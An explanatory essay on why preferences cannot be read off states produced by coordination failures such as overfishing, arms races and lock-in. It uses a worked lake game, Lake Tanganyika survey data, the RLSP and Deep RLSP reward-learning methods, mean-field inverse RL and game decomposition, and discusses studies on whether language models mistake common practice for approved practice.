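# Inferring Preferences From a World Shaped by Coordination Failure

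## The question and the terms it needs

Preference inference means estimating what people want from evidence such as their actions, their statements or the state they have left the world in. Economists do it when they study what people buy. AI researchers do it because people can't write down everything they care about, so a machine that acts for them has to learn some of it by watching them. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) write in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the field is growing, partly because researchers regard it as critical to the safety of advanced AI. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), searches for a reward function (a numerical score over outcomes) that would make sense of a person's behaviour.

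Inferring preferences from an outcome gets harder when the outcome depends on many people's choices. Each person can choose sensibly, and the result can still be one that none of them would have picked. The usual example is an overfished lake.

Crews of four to six fish at night around Uvira, a Congolese city at the northern end of Lake Tanganyika. They work from pairs of wooden boats, attracting the fish with lamps and lifting them out with a net. De Keyzer, Masilya Mulungula and colleagues, in *Local perceptions on the state of the fisheries and fisheries management* (2020), interviewed 1,019 people there who fish, trade or otherwise depend on the fishery. Of the 229 fishermen who answered one of the questionnaires, 28% named falling catches among their main problems. About one in five said they would keep fishing no matter how far their catches fell.

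Someone who saw only the boats would see crews going out every night onto a lake with fewer fish than before. Those trips fit three different explanations. The crews may care about tonight's catch and not about next year's. Each might gladly fish less if the rest did too, but gain nothing by staying ashore alone. Or they may have no other way to make a living; 69% of the fishermen said they took up the work for lack of a more profitable one.

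### The lake game

A small invented model makes the second reading exact. Ten fishers share a lake. Each chooses to fish lightly (h = 0) or heavily (h = 1), and fisher i earns

10 + 3hᵢ − (the number of *other* boats that fish heavily).

The payoff a fisher "earns" covers everything the fisher cares about, measured on one scale. Fishing heavily adds 3 to a fisher's own payoff and subtracts 1 from each of the other nine fishers' payoffs.

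| Other boats fishing heavily | Payoff from fishing lightly | Payoff from fishing heavily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |

In every row, a fisher earns 3 more by fishing heavily than by fishing lightly, so all ten do so and earn 4 each. If they had all fished lightly, they would have earned 10 each.

Everyone fishing heavily is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. A fisher who switched to light fishing alone would see their payoff drop from 4 to 1. Everyone fishing lightly is the social optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff. Each boat that switches to heavy fishing raises its owner's payoff by 3 but lowers the others' combined payoff by 9. The total therefore falls by 6 per boat, from 100 when everyone fishes lightly to 40 when everyone fishes heavily.

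A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Moving all ten boats from heavy to light fishing is one. A Pareto improvement can still fall short of the social optimum. If only five of the ten agree to fish lightly, they earn 5 each and the other five earn 9 each, so everyone does better than the 4 they earned when all fished heavily, but the total is only 70 instead of 100. A move to the social optimum can also leave someone worse off. If nine boats fish lightly and one fishes heavily, the heavy boat earns 13 and the others earn 9 each. Switching the last boat to light fishing would raise the total from 94 to 100, but its owner would lose 3 and could reasonably object. This difference matters when saying what "the fishers" prefer, because adding up payoffs assumes that one person's gain can offset another's loss, and a Pareto improvement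 doesn't require that assumption.

A situation like this is a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that everyone likes less than one they could have reached together. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives two conditions that are together enough to produce one. The selfish choice must give each person a better result whatever the others do, and everyone must prefer universal restraint to universal selfishness. The selfish outcome is then the only Nash equilibrium. The lake game meets both conditions, and no other combination of choices is an equilibrium because at least one fisher would still be fishing lightly and could gain 3 by switching.

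### Commons, arms races and lock-in

Unwanted states come about in more than one way, and the differences affect what behaviour can reveal.

The lake in the game is a commons, a resource with many users, each of whom keeps the whole gain from using more of it but shares the damage with the rest. Hardin, in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay, gives the arithmetic for a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly +1 from selling it and bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing. Fisheries economists had the idea earlier. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* traces it to a 1954 model by H. Scott Gordon, in which fishers compete away the profit the fishery could have yielded because no one clearly owns the fish.

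Hardin's version suggests that ruin is inevitable, but he later narrowed the claim to an "unmanaged" commons in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's original essay "conceptually flawed" because it blamed free will in a world of limits, whereas earlier economists had focused on property rights.

The lake game has no management at all, and the fishers play it once. Repetition changes the answer. Suppose they play every season, and agree that after the first breach anyone detects, all of them go back to heavy fishing for good. Dasdan gives the condition under which such a threat holds:

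(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

G is what a cheat gains in one season, here 3, and v is the loss per season once cooperation collapses, here 10 − 4 = 6. ψ is the chance of catching a cheat, and δ is the weight a fisher puts on next season relative to this one. The formula assumes no false alarms. If the others always catch a cheat, light fishing survives as long as δ is at least 1/3. If they catch one breach in ten, δ has to be at least 5/6. So the better state can last, but only if someone watches the boats and the fishers expect to be around next year.

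Arms races are harder to classify. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on why states that want peace still arm, Jervis (1978) compares two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player version of the lake game, each state does better by arming whatever its rival does. In the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag, the result each likes best, but a hunter whose partners leave to chase rabbits gets nothing. If an arms race is a Stag Hunt, each state most prefers mutual disarmament and least prefers being the only one without weapons, and it arms because it fears the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance problem because each side lacks assurance about what the other will do.

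In the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for the Stag Hunt, each player gets 1 if both hunt the stag, −1.2 for hunting it alone, and 0 for hunting hares, whatever the other does. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p expects p − 1.2(1 − p) from hunting the stag. This is above 0 only when p is above 1.2/2.2, so the player must be more than about 55% sure of the partner. Two players who both prefer stag but are each only 50% sure of the other will both hunt hares, and an observer who saw only that would wrongly infer that they prefer hare.

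Even the players' own papers can omit the comparison needed to infer their preferences. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded in favour of the railway. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The memorandum is therefore decent evidence of what Britain wanted given what Russia might do, but almost no evidence of what Britain wanted overall.

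The remaining route is lock-in, which arises in a coordination game, a situation with several equilibria in which each person wants to do what the others do. The textbook case is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side will do. People are locked in when they have settled on an equilibrium that is worse than another. Suppose all ten fishers land their catch on a muddy beach because the buyers wait there, and the buyers wait there because the boats land there. A beach by the road would suit everybody better, but the first boat to try it would find no one to sell to. The Stag Hunt is formally a coordination game too, but in the arms race people stay where they are because they fear what a rival might do to them, while on the beach they stay only because they would be worse off moving alone.

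| | Would one person gain by leaving the bad state alone? | Would the better state sustain itself once reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Commons | No. Restraint costs them whatever the others do | No. Each gains by slipping back, unless rules or repeated dealings stop them |
| Arms race as a dilemma | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Arms race as an assurance problem | No, as long as the others stay armed | Yes, while each trusts the others |
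| Lock-in | No, as long as the others stay put | Yes |

Every entry in the first column is "no" because each of these bad states is a Nash equilibrium. People staying in one is therefore weak evidence that they like it. The second column raises a separate problem for the observer. If people who all fished a lake lightly began to fish it heavily, the record would show them abandoning the state they all preferred. After a successful move to the better beach, by contrast, people's behaviour would match their preferences. Records from before such a move are little help, though. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people who have never lived in a cooperative equilibrium cannot judge from experience whether it is good or would last, so they have to imagine it.

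### Endorsed, trapped and contested states

An endorsed state is one that the people affected would keep over the attainable alternatives if they were informed and able to decide together. A trapped equilibrium is a state that each person sustains given what others do, though nearly all would leave it for an attainable alternative if the others left too. A contested state is one that some of the people affected would defend and others would change.

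In the lake game, ten heavy boats are a trapped equilibrium. Ten light boats are an endorsed state, though not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Nine light boats and one heavy one are a contested state, whose defender is the fisher who earns 13. None of these labels follows from the fishers' behaviour alone. Fishers on a second lake could get the same 3 for heavy fishing, and so produce the same catches, but like the heavy outcome best.

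"No one wanted it" is therefore a strong claim. It applies to nearly everyone affected, and it assumes that they understand their situation and could reach a better state. All three parts of the claim are doubtful for Lake Tanganyika, even though the case seems at first to fit the model closely.

Some of the Uvira fishermen's answers to De Keyzer and colleagues match what a fisher in the lake game would say. When asked for improvements, 39% proposed better enforcement of the existing rules. Pascal Masilya Mulungula, one of the researchers, explains in KU Leuven's summary, *Large-scale study* (2020), that the fishermen want, among other things, to stop unfair competition from people who use illegal gear. Yet respondents generally disagreed that there were too many fishermen and that the fishery should close for a few months a year. We might expect people who knew they were in a commons trap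 to welcome a closure that bound everyone.

One explanation is that the fishers do not think they are in a coordination failure. Dasdan notes that the payoffs in a model do not establish that the actors know restraint would benefit them all, which has to be assumed separately. De Keyzer and colleagues say that fishers tend to see the fish as unlimited and to blame poor catches on outdated gear and dimmer lamps. The fishers could also be partly right that overfishing is not the cause. The upper water has warmed, which has reduced the lake's productivity, and the data on stocks are poor. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reported that officials last assessed stocks across the whole lake in 1996. If the climate were the entire cause, fishing less would not bring the fish back, and the fishers would not be missing out on a better outcome.

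Interests conflict too. People who fish close to shore with mosquito nets catch juvenile fish, at an estimated cost to the fishery of $2.1 million a year, and many of them are impoverished women with no other way to catch fish. The enforcement that the fishermen ask for would end mosquito-net fishing and might well raise the total catch, but it would not be a Pareto improvement unless somebody compensated the women.

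Opinion also varies around the shore. An older survey for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, found that strong majorities of fishers in all four countries on the lake opposed capping the number of people who fish. Every group wanted more patrol boats and penalties for rule-breakers, but Zambia was the only country where most fishers favoured seasonal closures. It is now the only one that has diligently enforced an annual closure since the lake's joint authority introduced it in 2023. The Institute for Security Studies' *Overfishing forces Zambia's third Lake Tanganyika fishing ban* (2025) reports that, according to local fisheries officers, most fishers comply because they saw catches rise after earlier closures. These officers also enforce the ban, so they are not neutral sources. The article also reports that many people oppose the ban because the government gives little help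 to those with no other income. The Zambian fishery therefore looks contested, and some of the disagreement is about who bears the loss of income during the closed months.

Arms races can have defenders as well. Jervis allows that pressure from a military-industrial complex may lead a state to value weapons for their own sake. In such a state, some people would be sorry to see the race end.

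## What a system concludes when it assumes the world was optimized

An observer can infer what the fishers want from ten heavy boats only by assuming something about how the lake got that way. The simplest assumption is that someone arranged it because they liked it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned that assumption into an algorithm to address a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The robot optimizes whatever the reward includes and ignores the rest, and nobody can list everything a household robot should leave alone. But a house that people live in already reflects many of their unlisted wishes. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

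### Working backwards from one state

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) begins with a robot that finds a room in state s₀ after a person, Alice, has acted there for T steps. The robot can predict what any action would lead to, but it doesn't know Alice's reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. It has to find the weights, θ.

Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually picks the better action and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the reward she can expect from then on. If one of two actions is worth 3 more than the other, she picks it about 20 times as often. If they are worth the same, she is equally likely to pick either.

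For any given θ, this rule fixes the probability of a complete past. The robot multiplies together the probability of the starting state, of each choice Alice made and of each way the room responded. It never saw the past, though, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended in the room it sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over every past that ends in s₀.

RLSP looks for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible. It starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, each time following the gradient, the direction in which a shift in the weights makes s₀ more likely:

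∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ).

Each past that fits the room contributes a correction, and pasts more probable under the current guess count for more. In a world without chance events, the correction from one past is its feature counts minus the counts expected under the current guess from the same starting point. Suppose the current guess is that Alice doesn't mind breaking vases. Some of her predicted walks then go through the vase, but none of the pasts that end with an intact vase do. The correction for broken vases is therefore negative, and their weight drops below zero.

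Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain the idea in terms of effort in their plain-language account, *Learning preferences by looking at the world*. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, and few rewards would lead Alice to do it, so the inferred reward has to explain why she did. It doesn't have to explain dust on the vase, which gathers without effort. They also argue that people who keep a clean floor must care about dirt, because otherwise someone would have walked in with dirty shoes by now.

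That reasoning gives the wrong answer for the lake. Crews put a lot of effort into fishing every night, so the system infers that they want heavy fishing. It treats the depleted fish stock like a broken vase and infers that the crews didn't mind depleting it.

### What happened in the tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds. The robot combined the reward it had inferred with an incomplete instruction, such as "go to the purple door". At first, they told the robot where Alice had started.

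| Test | What the robot could see | What RLSP inferred | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | An intact vase on the short route to the door | Broken vases are bad, carpets slightly good | Walked around the vase |
| Toy train | A moving train that breaks if stepped on | Broken trains and vases are bad; the train's position doesn't matter | Avoided both |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that had started empty | Apples in the basket are good | Picked more apples, with no stated task at all |
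| Batteries | A running train, and one battery left of two | A running train is good, batteries are bad | Fed the train its battery |
| Distant vase | An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

Simpler rules did worse on most of these tests. A robot penalized for every departure from the starting state immediately broke the toy train to stop it moving. A robot penalized for making states unreachable spared the train but picked no apples. Neither robot delivered the battery when the stated task mentioned only the door. Both did spare the distant vase, however, while the RLSP robot broke it. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. When the RLSP robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it left the vase alone.

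The battery result is a small version of the lake problem. Alice had used up a battery to keep the train running, and RLSP inferred, in part, that she disliked batteries. The researchers explain that the robot could barely tell from what it saw whether she disliked batteries or liked having the train run. The mistake did no harm there, because either reward leads the robot to put the battery in the train. On the lake, a system that inferred that people disliked fish because they had used them up would do a great deal of harm.

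### The lake with one planner

RLSP models a single person, Alice. In the lake example, suppose that a single planner likewise decides how many of the ten boats fish heavily, and picks that number, k, with probability proportional to exp(0.1 × total payoff). The 0.1 sets how reliably the planner picks the better option.

The observer compares two hypotheses. If the fishers want a healthy lake, their payoffs are those of the lake game and total 100 − 6k. If they want heavy fishing, each still gains 3 by fishing heavily but no boat harms another, so the total is 100 + 3k. Every weight contains a factor of e¹⁰, which cancels.

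| | Wants a healthy lake | Wants heavy fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff with k heavy boats | 100 − 6k | 100 + 3k |
| Weight on k | exp(−0.6k) | exp(0.3k) |
| Weight on k = 10 | 0.00248 | 20.09 |
| Sum of the weights from k = 0 to 10 | 2.213 | 74.64 |
| Probability of ten heavy boats | 0.00112 | 0.269 |

Dividing 0.269 by 0.00112 gives about 240, so ten heavy boats favour "wants heavy fishing" by about 240 to 1. An observer who started out thinking the two equally likely would become more than 99% sure that the fishers want the lake as it is. Even an observer who started out 100 to 1 sure of the opposite would end up favouring "wants heavy fishing" by 2.4 to 1.

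Now let ten people choose separately, with the same 0.1. A fisher who sees m other boats fishing heavily compares 13 − m with 10 − m if the fishers want a healthy lake, and 13 with 10 if they want heavy fishing. The difference is 3 either way. Each fisher therefore fishes heavily with probability

exp(0.3) ÷ (1 + exp(0.3)) = 0.574,

and all ten do so with probability 0.574¹⁰, or about 0.004, under both hypotheses. The ratio is exactly 1. The harm from other boats is an external term, the part of a fisher's payoff that depends only on what others do, and it drops out of every fisher's decision.

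The 240-to-1 ratio therefore comes entirely from the assumption that one mind chose the outcome, though its size depends on how the planner is modeled. If the planner picks boat by boat instead of picking a number, the ratio is about 125 to 1, because there is only one way to have ten heavy boats but many ways to have five. If the planner is twice as reliable (0.2 instead of 0.1), the ratio is about 105,000 to 1. This last figure is more worrying, because it means the observer becomes more confident in its mistake when it assumes people are more sensible.

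### Why an old trap would look more wanted

Shah and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a past, it stays unsure of her reward, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a past, it still correctly infers what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice was taking care.

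A rough calculation shows how fast this builds up. Suppose Alice has two equally short routes across a room, one of them through the vase, and makes a separate choice each time she crosses. She avoids the vase 95% of the time if breaking it would lower her utility by 3, and half the time if she doesn't care. One crossing that leaves the vase intact favours "she cares" by only 1.9 to 1, but ten such crossings favour it by about 630 to 1.

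This is reasonable for vases but causes problems for traps. If all the boats have landed on the muddy beach for forty years, the beach looks like a vase that nobody has broken in that time. But no fisher could have gained by switching beaches alone in any of those years, so the later years add almost nothing to what the first one showed. Similarly, two seasons of ten heavy boats on the lake would raise the ratio from 240 to about 58,000 if one planner chose afresh each season, but it would still be 1 if ten people chose separately.

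Age doesn't always have this effect. In the apple test, assuming too long a past made the robot do worse, because it inferred that someone who had picked only two apples in 100 steps couldn't have wanted apples much. A small arsenal built up over a century might likewise suggest little interest in weapons. The traps that would gain false support with age are those that look carefully preserved, as lock-in does. Shah and colleagues varied the length of the past only in rooms with one person, so applying their result to arsenals and lock-in is an extrapolation.

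### The limits its inventors saw, and the 2021 version

Shah and colleagues describe their set-up as unrealistic in several ways. The robot knows exactly how its world works, and the researchers choose the features by hand. They also name three limits that matter more in a world with many people.

The inferred reward tends to favour the status quo, whereas people usually give a robot a task because they want something changed. In their plain-language account, Shah and Krasheninnikov note that RLSP would not learn to value tidiness from a messy room. The researchers combined the inferred reward with the reward for the task by adding them, using a weight that they tuned. They would rather have the robot notice when the two conflict and ask the person what they want.

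Another complication is that several people may have shaped the room. The researchers suggest splitting the inferred reward into the person's task and the background conditions they want kept, such as unbroken vases. A robot could then learn those conditions from many people who share them but have different tasks. This might work well in a shared house. But on the lake, the background condition is the fish stock, and each fisher's task depletes it. The split would help only if the model also included how the fishers affect each other.

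The last is about oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but didn't put there. RLSP would not infer that preference because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems. A trapped equilibrium also breaks the link between what people did and what they like, but in the opposite way, since people produced the overfished lake and don't want it.

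*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method beyond grid worlds. Adding up every possible past is infeasible for a simulated body with many joints, so the paper's algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict the action that led to a state and another to predict the state before it. The algorithm uses them to simulate backwards from the observed state, then simulates forwards again from the resulting past state, and adjusts the reward until both runs contain the same features. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned a policy that balanced fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

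They compared Deep RLSP with a much cruder rule, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for making things look as they do now. On running backwards, given ten snapshots, the crude rule scored 12,829 and Deep RLSP 7,917, against 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. On balancing a pole, the crude rule scored 3 out of 1,000, against 335 for Deep RLSP. The crude rule's success at running backwards is less surprising given that a single trained agent had produced every snapshot. Rewarding a robot for reproducing the present state works well when that state is the work of someone competent who got their way.

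Deep RLSP also changes the result about old traps. The researchers start training with a short assumed past and lengthen it only to make training easier, so its length no longer represents how long Alice has been acting. A state's age alone would therefore not raise the algorithm's confidence in that state's value. The algorithm would still attribute the state to one optimizer. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in realistic settings "the state is a result of joint optimization" by many people, each under constraints that the others impose, and they expect such settings to need new algorithms. They also mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The observer can therefore be misled even in a world with one person.

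### Treating a population as one decision-maker

Other researchers had already met the same problem while trying to learn rewards from whole populations. They use mean field games, which model a very large crowd of identical members. Each member responds to the overall distribution of the others (the mean field) rather than to individuals. In equilibrium, each member's behaviour is the best response to that distribution, and everyone's behaviour together produces it.

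In 2018 Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed treating the population as one decision-maker whose state is the distribution, whose action is the rule everyone follows, and whose reward is the average over all members. This makes it possible to apply ordinary single-agent IRL. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this works only when the population is fully cooperative, so that all members share the average as their own reward. The single decision-maker picks the social optimum, which members who each pursue their own interests generally don't reach.

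Chen and colleagues replace the shortcut with a different comparison. The population-level method takes the reward people got and subtracts the best average they could have reached if everyone had changed together. The individual-level method subtracts the best that one member could have reached by changing alone while everyone else carried on. Both look for a reward that brings the gap up to zero, which means that the observed behaviour was the best available. The lake game shows what the difference amounts to:

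| Hypothesis | Gap if all could change together | Gap if one could change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a healthy lake | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Wants heavy fishing | 13 − 13 = 0 | 13 − 13 = 0 |

The population-level method rules out the true payoffs, because fishers who wanted a healthy lake and acted as a single agent would never have ended up with 4 each. The individual-level method rules out neither the true payoffs nor the false hypothesis, and no further improvement to the model of how fishers choose will distinguish between them on this evidence.

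Chen and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. With enough data, the true reward is among those that bring the gap to zero, but it need not be the only one.

The experiments used five simulated games, each with 100 agents and 50 time steps. In two of them, virus infection and a left-or-right choice, the agents behaved cooperatively, at the social optimum. In the other three, they behaved as self-interested players in equilibrium. One of these three, about investment in product quality, works like an arms race. At each step, a firm gains 0.03 for every point of its own quality and loses 0.2 for every point of the industry's average, so a general improvement leaves every firm worse off.

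The researchers scored each learned reward by working out the social optimum it implied and measuring how far the resulting behaviour lay from the true social optimum. To make the test harder, they also changed the rules by which the games evolve and measured again. Lower numbers are better:

| Game | Observed behaviour | Individual-level error | Population-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality | Self-interested | 0.31 | 1.13 |
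| Malware spread | Self-interested | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Self-interested | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Cooperative | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left or right | Cooperative | 0.68 | 0.73 |

In the product quality and malware games, the population-level method's errors are more than three times as large as the individual-level method's. In rock-paper-scissors, the difference is within the spread between runs, even though the players are fully self-interested. Before the rule change, the individual-level method came close to expert performance in all three self-interested games, and the population-level method was further from it. Both did well in the cooperative games, but the individual-level method needed less data because it learns from each of the 100 agents, while the population-level method uses only their average. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated battles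 between two groups of 64 fighters.

These are good results for the individual-level method, but they don't show that it can recover what a group wants from an equilibrium. Two rewards can explain the same equilibrium equally well and imply different social optima, as the two hypotheses about the lake do. The theorem doesn't determine which of them the method will infer.

Later work has kept the individual-level view and extended the mathematics. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, allow for rewards that are not weighted sums of features. In a traffic game where drivers' preferences between routes reverse with conditions, their method cut the error in predicting behaviour by more than a factor of ten compared with a weighted-sum model of similar size. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy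 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, cover populations whose members care about their long-run average reward instead of discounting the future. In their tests on malware and consumer choice, the recovered behaviour closely matched the original.

Both groups acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. They choose among these rewards using maximum causal entropy, which picks the most random behaviour that still matches the observed statistics. Both also hold the rest of the population at its observed distribution while fitting the reward. This is the right way to model a driver who can't affect the traffic, but it leaves out what drivers would think of a road on which everyone had changed their habits.

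### Do language models take common practice for approved practice?

Language models learn from a record of what people do and say, and people increasingly ask them what others want. A model that treated "most people do this" as "people approve of this" would make the one-planner mistake, even though it runs none of these algorithms and has no explicit planner.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from law. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated legal scholar Christopher Jaeger's negligence experiment, using seven language models as the subjects. Each model read about an accident that happened after someone skipped a precaution, then rated that person's negligence on a 21-point scale. The versions differed in whether 90% or 10% of people were said to take the precaution, and in whether it was cheap or expensive relative to the harm it prevents.

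When the precaution was common, Jaeger's human participants rated skipping it 4.98 points more negligent. The models, playing ordinary people with assigned backgrounds, shifted by 9.71 points, nearly twice as much. Prevalence moved their ratings about 2.2 times as much as cost did. Without the assigned backgrounds, the gap was smaller, with prevalence moving ratings by 8.50 points and cost by 6.75.

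These 2025 models gave common practice a lot of weight in judging conduct, more than people do. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. What others do is fair evidence of what can be expected of one person, so a fisher who fishes heavily when nine other boats do the same is less to blame than one who does so when the other nine fish lightly. But it would be a mistake to conclude from common practice that the fishers approve of the result, and Arbel didn't ask the models about approval.

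*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) is closer to preference inference, because it looks at how models derive preferences from reports of human behaviour. Models that read about a bias in a human experiment tended to adopt it, about equally whether the experiment had more than 10,000 participants or fewer than 50. The tendency weakened when copying people meant losing money, but didn't disappear. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found a similar tendency in model-driven agents that played ten rounds of a point-sharing game in small societies with arbitrary group labels. Agents that had watched members of their group favour each other did the same afterwards, by roughly 3.5 to 8 points out of 10 in 11 of the 15 models tested for this. This shows conformity in the agents' behaviour, which is different from a belief that the group endorses the practice.

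Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), models' stated beliefs moved towards the majority view in a community while their actions moved away from it, unless the prompt mentioned the value of following norms. Some models also distinguish fairly well between what is likely and what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six models 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified people from different demographic groups. They asked who was likely to do better and, separately, who should. Their score is the share of equal verdicts on the "should" question minus the share on the "likely" question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55, so it often predicted unequal treatment without recommending it. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, so it gave equal verdicts less often on the "should" question than on the "likely" one.

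A model can score low here without approving of whatever is common. GPT-5.5 mostly gave equal verdicts to both questions, so its failing, if it is one, was a reluctance to describe discrimination. The scores also depend on wording, since removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt moved a model's average by up to 0.46. And because the gap between what happens and what ought to happen is well known in the case of discrimination, a model could handle that subject well and still assume that a crowded fishery reflects what the fishers want.

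An older result suggests that the influence can also run the other way, from a model's idea of what is ideal to its idea of what is normal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked a model for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, then for the ideal amount, and then for a sample. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would describe a trapped equilibrium to a model and ask whether the people in it want it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) has an adaptable design. It separately asks a model whether an observer ought to report what they saw, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. A test for traps would also need to ask whether the people involved would keep things as they are if they could all change at once.

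## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a wanted outcome from an unwanted one

An observer who treats the ten fishers as separate people can't conclude that they want heavy fishing, but has no reason to conclude that they want light fishing either. More data of the same kind can't show which they want, and neither can several other kinds that look more promising.

### The lake's twin

In the lake game, each heavy boat costs every other fisher 1. Now imagine a second lake with so many fish that the boats don't affect each other's catches. On this twin, which is the "wants heavy fishing" hypothesis turned into a real place, fisher i earns

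10 + 3hᵢ,

where hᵢ is again 1 for heavy fishing and 0 for light. Heavy fishing still adds 3 to a fisher's payoff, so everyone fishes heavily here too. But they earn 13 each, the most anyone can earn on the twin, and all fishing lightly would cost each of them 3 instead of raising their payoff from 4 to 10. The same ten boats are a trapped equilibrium on one lake and an endorsed state on the other.

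Games like these, which differ only in their external terms, are strategically equivalent. The lake has many such relatives. Suppose each heavy boat costs every other fisher c:

| Cost c to each other fisher | Each earns if all fish lightly | Each earns if all fish heavily | Better for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (heavy boats help the others) | 10 | 22 | Heavy |
| 0 (the twin) | 10 | 13 | Heavy |
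| 1/3 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 1 (the lake) | 10 | 4 | Light |

The crews behave identically in every row. Whether they like the outcome depends on whether c is below or above 1/3, but c never affects anyone's decision.

That remains true if the fishers make occasional mistakes or learn by trial and error which option has the higher payoff. An observer who watches them for longer can measure the 3 more precisely but learns nothing about c.

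A milder version of this problem occurs in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to a person's reward doesn't change what that person should do, so the constant can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity unproblematic because it leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. That is true for one person acting alone. In a game, however, the added amount can vary with what the other players do, as long as it is the same for all of the player's own options. It can then reverse the player's ranking of outcomes without changing any of the player's choices.

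### Dividing a game into two parts

Other games have twins too. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows how to split any finite game into a part that drives behaviour and a part that doesn't. The part that doesn't, called the nonstrategic component, is a player's payoff averaged over the player's own options while the others' choices are held fixed. A fisher who sees m other heavy boats gets 10 − m from fishing lightly and 13 − m from fishing heavily, which average 11.5 − m. Subtracting that average leaves +1.5 for fishing heavily and −1.5 for fishing lightly. In the twin, the average is 11.5 and the remainder is the same.

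The nonstrategic component has no effect on the equilibria of a game, including those in which players randomize. But it does affect whether those equilibria are any good. Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game with a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes) has a strategically equivalent version whose pure equilibria are exactly its Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning those that no Pareto improvement can better. The proof builds this version in two steps:

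1. Shift each player's payoffs, by amounts that depend only on what the others do, until everyone gets 0 at every pure equilibrium.
2. Take a large fixed amount from a player wherever that player could not reach an equilibrium by changing only their own action.

No player's incentives change in either step. Everyone now gets 0 at the equilibria, while at any other outcome nobody gets more than 0 and at least one player gets less. So for any trap an observer sees, some set of preferences would produce the same behaviour and make the trap the best available outcome.

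A similar trick turns a good equilibrium into a bad one by imposing a large penalty on each player whenever all the *others* play their part in the equilibrium. No player can avoid the penalty by deviating alone, so incentives stay the same. But if two or more players deviated together, everyone would escape it.

The decomposition also explains why the one-planner mistake is so hard to detect. The lake is what game theorists call a potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives. Here that function is 3 times the number of heavy boats, since each switch to heavy fishing raises both it and the switcher's payoff by 3. Apart from a fixed 100, this is also the total payoff on the twin. The ten fishers on the real lake therefore as a group behave just like a single planner who wants what the twin's fishers want and chooses boat by boat. An observer who assumes such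 a planner will find that "wants heavy fishing" fits the data perfectly, including how often a boat fishes lightly by mistake, and so cannot tell from the data that the model is wrong.

The size of the nonstrategic component doesn't measure how badly behaviour could mislead, because it depends on how the analyst lists the options. If we count heavy fishing as two options, one with blue nets and one with green, the average over a fisher's options rises from 11.5 − m to 12 − m, though nothing about the lake has changed. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing with matching pennies, a simple two-player guessing game that has no nonstrategic component until one of its strategies is listed twice. The lake is a trap because the component depends on m, and that dependence remains however the options are listed.

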